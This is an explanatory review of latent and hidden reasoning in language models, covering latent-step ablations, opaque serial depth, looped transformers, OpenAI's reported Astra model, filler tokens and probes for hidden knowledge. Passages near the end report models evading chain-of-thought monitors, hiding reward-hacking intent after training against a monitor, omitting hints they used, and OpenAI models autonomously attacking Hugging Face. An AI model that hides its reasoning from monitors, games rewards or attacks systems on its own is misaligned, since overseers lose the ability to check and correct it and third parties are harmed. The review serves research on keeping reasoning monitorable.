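Zou and colleagues converted Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After supervised training, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 78.4% on MATH-500, against 78.2% for a text-only model. After reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces what led to success, the agent scored 84.6% and the text-only model 82.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The agent had a much clearer lead on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites, where it scored 42.5% against 32.0%. Across all 11 benchmarks,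 Zou and colleagues report a relative improvement of 10.4%, with 36–55% fewer tokens and answers in about half the time.

They also changed the latent vectors while the model solved problems from MATH-500. When they inserted vectors from a different problem, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 44.8%, so the model clearly used the vectors' content. But when they replaced each vector with the embedding of the nearest token, accuracy only fell to 82.6%. At 14 billion parameters, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 87.2%.

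An embedding from the vocabulary carries no more information than a token. These agents therefore kept nearly all of their accuracy with a channel as narrow as an ordinary model's. This isn't surprising, since the adapter had learned to imitate word embeddings. The latent steps seem to work much like a terse written draft, and the savings come mainly from taking fewer steps. The experiment shows that such a draft is useful, but not that the model needed vectors to write it.

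### Do latent steps do the work?

A model may improve after latent training without using its latent steps to reason. Kshirsagar (2026) tested this with chess in *The Weight of Silence*. He trained Qwen3-14B to explain and choose moves, replaced part of the written explanation with four latent steps, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, compared with 52% for a model given reinforcement learning with written reasoning. He then replaced the latent vectors in both versions of the model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and counted legal moves on the same 100 boards.

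| What the four latent steps contained | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (steps removed) | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model's own score in this table is 58% instead of 61% because repeated runs varied slightly. A fixed vector with no information about the board worked as well as the real vectors. When Kshirsagar repeated the test after reinforcement learning with 1,000 boards, removing the steps lowered the score slightly, but replacing their content still made no difference. He concludes that the improvement is in the weights and that the model does not use the latent steps as a scratchpad.

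That conclusion is well supported for this model, but chess may have been an unfavorable test. The model found the best move on only 9–10% of boards at every stage of training, so it showed little sign of doing useful calculation that the latent steps could contain. Judging whether a move is legal also might not require intermediate steps.

The last row of the table matters for interpreting other studies that replace latent steps with zeros. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the model processes in training, so it can disrupt the model even if the original vector contained nothing important. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set single latent steps to zero in Coconut and in CODI, a similar design that learns by imitating a model that reasons in text. This changed several models' answers on about 10–20% of GSM8K problems, and mostly on fewer than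 10% of commonsense questions. The difference suggests that arithmetic depends more on the latent steps. The size of the effect is less certain, because the unusual input may have caused some of the changes.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, used a different test design, and their results depended heavily on what replaced the latent vectors. They looked at problems that their 8-billion-parameter model had solved with the help of latent steps. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when they replaced the latent vectors with zeros, but only to 90.5% with random vectors of the same length. Skipping the latent steps lowered it to 81.0%. They infer that the latent steps perform specific and important computation. The random-vector result is evidence against this, because replacing all the content lowered accuracy less than skipping the steps did. The sample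 also seems small, possibly only 21 problems, since all of these percentages are multiples of 1/21.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent mode early instead of using replacement vectors. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, Coconut and CODI almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. They then trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in latent steps, so that all three methods had the same training data. On the logic tests, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering immediately. Coconut's success on ProsQA, the original evidence for parallel search, therefore probably came from its training rather than its latent steps.

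On math problems the models did use their latent steps, although written reasoning was 3.5 to 29.3 points more accurate. The latent vectors often resembled ordinary written working. In one problem, a girl spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The tokens closest to successive vectors included the subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that changing Coconut's latent steps had little effect on its answers, and describes them as placeholders that tend to pick up shortcuts in the data.

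Other results are more favorable to latent reasoning. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared two variants of Coconut with models that answered immediately, reasoned in text or wrote meaningless pause tokens. The latent models did best on problems that required more steps than any they were trained on. Pause tokens also give a model extra time to compute, so time alone doesn't explain the advantage. In *TAC-CoT* (2026), adding latent steps to a model that uses tools raised its average accuracy from 42.0% to 45.4%, and a single latent step was enough to reach 44.9%. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that early latent steps bring the model closer to the answer, while later ones add little and can do harm. Later steps would probably help more if vectors were a much better medium for long reasoning than text.

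None of these experiments adds latent steps to a model whose weights stay exactly as they were. *TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The first stage of its method freezes the original weights and trains a small added component to produce latent vectors and insert them into the context. On Qwen3-4B, this raised the average score over four benchmarks from 56.6% to 63.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same 15,000 solutions lowered it to 54.3%.

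However, most of the increase comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The score there rose from 16.2% to 39.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model must often have failed to give a valid answer, perhaps because it ran out of space or used the wrong format. On the other three benchmarks, the average rose from 70.0% to 71.2%. The added component had also learned from the training data, so even this small gain does not come purely from knowledge that the frozen weights already contained.

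### Why discrete tokens help

Writing has advantages that latent reasoning has to replace, the first of which is error correction. If a hidden state represents a subtotal of 30 slightly inaccurately, a latent model passes the inaccuracy on, and later steps can add to it. When a model writes "30", the next step receives the same embedding that "30" always has. Digital electronics is reliable for the same reason. Each component restores a slightly distorted signal to a clean 0 or 1.

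*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested this with a model that writes some tokens between latent steps. When the researchers added random noise to the hidden states, the model lost less accuracy on GSM8K than Coconut did. Compared with ordinary written reasoning, its written tokens included a much larger share of numbers and fewer function words and punctuation marks. The model apparently learned to write down the results that most need to be accurate.

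Rounding also has a drawback, since it forces the model to choose. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) describes a trade-off between exploring and calculating. A state that commits firmly to one option allows precise steps but rules out alternatives, while an undecided state keeps the alternatives but accumulates errors. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why Coconut did so well on ProsQA and so badly on GSM8K. The explanation fits the arithmetic results but fits ProsQA less well, because Coconut hardly needs its latent steps there.

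Discrete tokens also suit reinforcement learning. A model that writes its reasoning picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so several attempts at the same problem take different routes. Training compares the attempts and makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. The usual methods calculate a ratio for each token:

ρ = p_new(token) / p_old(token)

A latent step has no such ratio, because the same text always leads to the same vector. The model computes that one vector rather than choosing it from options with known probabilities.

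Zou and colleagues, in their work on agents, and Yang and colleagues both solve the problem by leaving latent steps out of the calculation. Reinforcement learning can still teach a model when to enter latent mode and how to use the result. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 79.3% on the MATH-500 problems where the model used latent steps. The share of problems where the model used them fell from 81% to 58%. A text-only model scored 80.6% without reinforcement learning, so latent reasoning still had no advantage in accuracy.

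Kshirsagar tried to let reinforcement learning explore different latent thoughts. At each latent step, his chess model randomly picked one of the 20 most likely tokens and used its embedding. The share of legal moves rose from 44% to 50%, while the original version had gone from 48% to 61% in the same number of training steps. This was one small experiment, but it doesn't support the idea that latent steps would become useful if training could explore them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) got its best results by training a model with continuous thoughts and then letting it reason in ordinary tokens. Continuous thoughts can evidently be useful in training even if the finished model doesn't use them.

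The last advantage of text tokens is parallel training. Every input token in a training text is available in advance, so the model can process the whole text at once. In Coconut, each latent vector depends on the one before, so an example with n latent steps requires n + 1 passes in sequence. Wang and colleagues reduced this to two or three parallel passes, but their method is approximate and uses up to 50% more computation. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) returns to discrete steps by converting the continuous states into special latent tokens, which a model can learn to predict in the same way as text. These tokens make the reasoning shorter than it would be in words, but they give up the greater capacity of continuous vectors, which was the original reason for moving away from text.

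## How far a model can reason without writing

Written and latent steps allow equally long chains of computation, but only written steps leave text that people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this difference by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through something readable. In an ordinary model, the chain ends whenever the software picks a token. Cached results don't extend it, because only higher layers can use them. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, where people or monitoring software can check it.

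### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a rough guide to this depth, but in unusual designs it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and count how many must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first four additions can happen at the same time, and so can the next two. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

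The depth of a network is the smallest number of rounds in which a circuit of reasonable size could compute the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table that lists the right output for every possible input. Nobody can find the smallest depth for a large network, so researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits of 4,490 rounds for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, both for the longest input the model accepts.

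Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed its own version of the measure. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, S is the number of tokens in the sequence, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from the sums in each layer, most of which run over the D numbers of a hidden state and one over the earlier tokens. For a model with 60 layers, a D of 8,192 and a sequence of 262,144 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 18:

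60 · (4 · 13 + 18 + 17) = 60 · 87 = 5,220

Doubling the sequence length would add only 60 steps, or about 1%, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth. Within that sequence, the depth is the same whether the model answers immediately or writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first.

Latent steps multiply the depth, because no readable token separates one step from the next. Ten steps like those in Coconut would give this model a depth of 52,200, and a thousand would give it 5.22 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, which the example model would exceed with four latent steps. Writing a token alongside each hidden state, as the full-bandwidth transformer does, doesn't reduce the depth, since the longest chain can bypass the tokens. If a model stores vectors in a permanent memory and builds on them in later conversations,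 its architecture sets no upper limit on the depth.

All these figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, and if developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as vectors, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data. This rule lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable if ordinary later training has turned it into gibberish, so a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

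### Readable or not: DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on that decision. It is a text diffusion model, which starts with a block of random tokens and turns it into text by revising the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

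*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth under both assumptions. If nobody can read the vectors, all 48 steps form a single opaque chain with a depth of 608,016. Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which DiffusionGemma is based, has a depth of 21,235, so the chain is 28.6 times as deep. If the vectors count as readable, the chain ends after every step, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

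To decide between the two, the researchers removed information from the vectors. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when each vector kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3%. Most tokens above that threshold appeared in the final text at the same position or a nearby one, or were similar to tokens that did. The vectors seem to contain rough drafts of the text more than a separate line of reasoning. In tests, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's chains of thought as from Gemma 4's.

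This is good evidence that the smaller figure is right for this model, but it may not apply to others, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors toward the embeddings of real tokens. Even readable drafts don't fully explain how the model reached its answer, since every token can change at each step and later tokens can influence earlier ones. Under Redwood's rule, the vectors would probably still count as opaque, because a blend of several embeddings never occurs in ordinary text.

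The numbers also depend on the method of counting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have less depth than others, but their example had only 28 layers and a sequence of 512 tokens. Engels and colleagues give one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, a depth of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the standard Gemma 4 31B. The higher figure is also above Redwood's maximum for open models, presumably because Redwood allows more powerful basic operations and calculates tighter limits. Ratios between similar models are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

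### Looped transformers and the dispute over Astra

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times before it picks a token. If the 60-layer model from the example ran its middle 20 layers three times, it would have a depth of 8,700, the same as a 100-layer model. Sheffield and colleagues note that 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate layers, so a looped model isn't necessarily unusually deep. But a developer could keep increasing its depth by adding loops, without adding any layers.

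Loops get more performance out of a model of a given size, which makes them commercially attractive. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50–90% less computing power. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, with more computation between one written token and the next, although the article describes the final answer as its only natural-language output.

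On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used this technique in its new model, Astra. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, writes that the report's source was an anonymous person who knew about the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, said that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several other safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

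Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the loops to keep the model's reasoning legible.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra doesn't reason through long chains of latent steps. It could still be much deeper than the models just before it, whose depth OpenAI has not published. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep.

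OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to tell from its chain of thought what it is doing. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the difference disappeared, but Astra's were still less informative in a few tests.

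Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave both models instructions about the form or content of their chains of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, but it apparently could not hide reasoning that it had to write out to solve a task. Monitors with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught much more than monitors with access only to its reasoning.

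The system card doesn't settle whether loops contributed to this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but doesn't say the same about the shorter reasoning or Astra's ability to solve problems without writing. OpenAI also found that control increased together with the ability to solve problems without writing, which greater depth could plausibly improve. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear but say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

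### What models can solve without writing

Depth describes how much a model could compute between tokens. To test how much models actually compute, the UK AI Security Institute gave them competition mathematics problems to answer without any written reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, meaning how long people need for problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warns that the second figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

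An increase of this size doesn't require a matching increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention a training method that teaches a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass, without adding layers. Models therefore need to write out some of their reasoning only until training makes better use of the layers they already have.

Earlier experiments tested whether models benefit when researchers insert filler tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. At the time, models seemed to need special training to use filler.

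Greenblatt later found that more capable models benefit without such training. With 300 numbers as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that required three steps rose from 18% to 34%, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recount. They found similar gains in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
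|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall two numerical facts and add them | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues applied the output layer to hidden states from all layers, which shows the tokens those states most resemble. In one addition problem, they found the two facts, 77 and 35, and then the sum, 112. Across many such problems, the first fact was clearest at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the hidden states usually still contained both facts but not the sum, which means the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

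The model also used what it had stored at the dots. For problems that required adding a given number to one recalled fact, the researchers copied the key-value cache at 100 dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler does not increase opaque serial depth, because each dot only adds another pass through the same layers. It helps by letting the model do more work in parallel, such as recalling two facts at different positions. In the equations task, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers with and without dots, but were spread over more positions with dots. Dots placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because those positions can't attend to a question that comes later.

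These experiments keep the weights fixed, so the gains show that the models could do more than they did when they had to answer immediately. The gains do not show that the models needed a wider channel than text, since the dots carried no information about the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that filler also changes token positions and attention patterns, so extra computation may not explain the whole effect. It also found that different models benefit from different kinds of filler. Some models gain very little. For example, Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on Brauer and colleagues' letter task but not on addition.

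### Should reasoning stay readable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, so that they can reason at length but only in steps that people can follow. Complexity theorists widely believe that low-depth circuits can't solve some problems that longer computations can, including a general form of planning. If so, a model with limited opaque depth would have to write down at least part of any complicated plan, including a harmful one. Astra apparently couldn't hide reasoning that a task required, which is consistent with this argument.

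Readable reasoning has also helped people investigate what models did. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

A model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer. Brauer and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models relied on hints in the prompt but, in several settings, mentioned them less than 20% of the time. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that strong training against a chain-of-thought monitor can produce a model that still cheats for reward but hides its intent from the monitor. Such training can make the chain of thought a less complete record without changing the architecture, so the model's opaque serial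 depth can stay the same.

This weakens the case for keeping the text bottleneck regardless of the drawbacks. Pachocki expects that monitoring chains of thought could become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, though he also thinks developers can strengthen it. If he is right, a company that avoids loops and latent steps might give up cheaper or more capable models and still lose much of the benefit of readable reasoning. Kahn mentions that hidden reasoning has another commercial advantage because competitors find it harder to train their own models on it.

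Researchers may also be able to read hidden states directly. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate results at filler tokens in 82–94% of cases without training a probe. They listed the 50 tokens that stood out most in the hidden states compared with other problems, then had a language model pick out the likely results. The method worked for numbers and names in problems with a few clear steps. But a plan or a motive might not correspond to any single token, and an investigator wouldn't know in advance what kind of result to look for. A chain of thought can express plans and motives in ordinary sentences, though the model sometimes leaves them out.

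## Facts and images a model represents but does not report

Hidden states often contain intermediate results that a model never writes down. They might also contain facts that the model gets wrong when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 samples, it sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

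A stored fact can get lost in three places on its way to the answer:

1. It never reaches the hidden states. The weights contain the fact, but the question fails to bring it up.
2. It is in a hidden state but does not affect the output.
3. The correct answer has some probability, but the software never samples it.

If a fact never reaches the hidden states, no output channel could convey it, however wide, so the interface does not cause that loss. In the other two cases, someone could recover the fact by reading the same computation differently, so the interface causes the loss.

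Softmax gives every token a probability above 0, so any answer would appear with enough sampling. The chance that an answer with probability p never appears in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 0.3% and n = 1,000. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples is therefore probably less than 0.3% likely, which for most users is effectively 0.

### Knowledge as ranking

To compare what a model contains with what it expresses, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank answers. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each one a score, and form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer:

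K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

If K is 1, the score ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

The study used two main kinds of output score. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. The other is the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which reads the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the candidate answer. The table shows the scores for the Volvo question.

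| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

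Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs, and only the probe ranks all eight correctly. But even its highest score, 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", puts the chance that the answer is correct slightly below half. K depends only on the order of the scores, so "perfect knowledge" in this sense doesn't require much confidence.

The full study covered about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and added the true answer if it wasn't among them. The probe gave the highest K for all three models on all four topics. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

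Ranking answers by asking the model to judge them always worked better than ranking them by the probability that the model would write them. For Llama, this closed most of the gap. A lot of what looks hidden when a model has to produce an answer is therefore available in its output when someone asks it to judge one instead.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. The output layer's rank limit is unlikely to explain why the model never gave these answers, because it hardly restricts which answer a model can make the most likely.

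Luck can't explain most of these cases either. The models produced an average of more than 200 different answers to each question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first. Luck matters more on questions with few candidate answers, like the one about the Volvo.

The probe was less useful for improving answers. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probability raised accuracy to 22.3%, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing true answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, but that isn't achievable in practice because someone must already know the true answer to add it.

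### What the probe might add

Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers, so some of the knowledge it appears to find might come from that training. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions that did not appear in the test. For the questions about spouses, they also made sure that no couple appeared in both sets with the names reversed. Halving the number of training questions made little difference to the probe. The probe is very unlikely to have learned from these questions who makes the Volvo B58.

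However, a probe could still learn what correct answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, a probe that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would rank both correct answers highest. The correct and incorrect training examples may also differ in style as well as truth, because the correct ones were the models' own most likely answers, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The study compared the probe with scores based on output probabilities, which doesn't rule out that the probe relied on such clues.

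Other studies suggest that the problem is real. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four attempts at each of 39 questions. It picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with about 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line succeeded 35 times. Most groups of four included an attempt with no usable answer, which was easy to avoid. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe succeeded 27 times and the simple selector 24, too small a difference to be conclusive.

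Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) likewise found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. They therefore designed a test with one-word answers. A model read the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid.

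Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its hidden states did much better. The researchers tested the probe only on forms of argument it had not seen in training. Given a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, the probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The figure was still 90% when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones, so the probe wasn't just responding to vocabulary.

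Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's own output scores and calculated the margin between the two possible answers:

m = z_yes − z_no

Without any probe, m ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time. The model had distinguished them fairly well, but it always answered "yes" because m was positive in every case. Subtracting one fixed number from m raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 82%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than m did.

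This is a clear loss at the interface, because the software discarded information that was in the output scores. The loss was easy to fix without access to the hidden states. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

That conclusion doesn't fully account for *Inside-Out*. Subtracting a fixed number from every score changes which answers are above zero but not their order. K depends only on order, so badly placed thresholds can't explain the 40% gap. The comparable figure in the logic experiment is the probe's advantage over m, which was about 8 percentage points in the smallest model and less than 1 in the largest. It is unclear why the gap was so much larger for facts. The probe may have found information that the output scores lack or used stylistic clues, or the prompt's wording may have led the models to judge answers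 poorly.

The gap between hidden states and output scores also depends on the task. Villuri and colleagues asked models where an ant would end up after a few moves on a grid. The wrong positions were correct answers to other problems, so the coordinates alone did not show which positions were wrong. On short paths, the probe ranked a true position above a false one 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the output scores. On longer paths, the probe did so 58% of the time and the output scores 54%, apparently because the models had not worked out the position.

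### Recognized but not recalled

Even if the *Inside-Out* probe reads real knowledge, it does so only after the researchers have supplied the answer. The result shows that the model can recognize "Volvo Buses" as a good answer, but not that any hidden state contained that answer when the model was about to reply. If none did, the fact got lost before it reached the interface, and a wider output would have made no difference. Gekhman and colleagues compare these cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which is also a failure of recall.

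Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on Wikipedia facts without using probes. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it in the original passage. Frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts but could not recall 25–33% without written reasoning. With reasoning, that share fell to 11–12%.

The failures were concentrated on facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier work usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them. That may still be true of small models, but it explains little of the difference here.

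The models also had trouble when a question reversed the order in which the facts appeared in the source. For example, a model may encode the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models and was easier for nine of the 13. The models had evidently learned the connection in both directions and could recognize the right answer, but had trouble producing it.

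Larger models mainly improved at storing facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts missing from the model fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that the models had encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40%.

This suggests that retrieval is the main problem, since the models could write the same names when they saw the original passages. The argument is a little weaker for reverse questions. The encoding test never requires the model to write the answers to these questions, so the evidence comes from multiple choice.

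Some of these facts may have reached a hidden state in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro and been lost afterwards, but nobody outside the companies can examine the hidden states to check. The effect of the prompt suggests that most of the facts never reached a hidden state. If so, a better question might recover them, but a new output layer or a direct channel for vectors would not.

### How writing brings facts back

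A model can improve its own prompt by reasoning in writing. In Calderon and colleagues' experiment, reasoning let frontier models recall 40–65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The models also gave more consistent answers when they reasoned, so the improvement didn't come from making more varied guesses.

This is surprising because questions like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" don't require any steps. To look for an explanation, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. They used 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Reasoning made the models more likely to answer correctly in one attempt. It often had a larger effect on the share of questions they answered correctly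 at least once in up to 100 attempts, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

One reason is that writing gives the model more time to compute. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into reasoning mode.

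On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse. No amount of filler was as good as real reasoning, although filler came fairly close on a single attempt. The paper reports average accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% with real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning helps too, because recalling one fact makes related facts easier to recall. The paper calls this factual priming. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the tenth king of Nepal was "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its earlier reasoning, except the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. It still answered correctly. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

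The model can also use a list of the first nine kings to rule out names, so this example may involve some inference as well as recall. But on both sets of questions, lists of facts helped more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts. On EntityQuestions, a short list worked as well as the full reasoning text.

Priming can also lead a model to a wrong answer, because the facts the model generates may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 32.2% were right when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, false facts still made a correct answer less likely, but the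 effect was much smaller.

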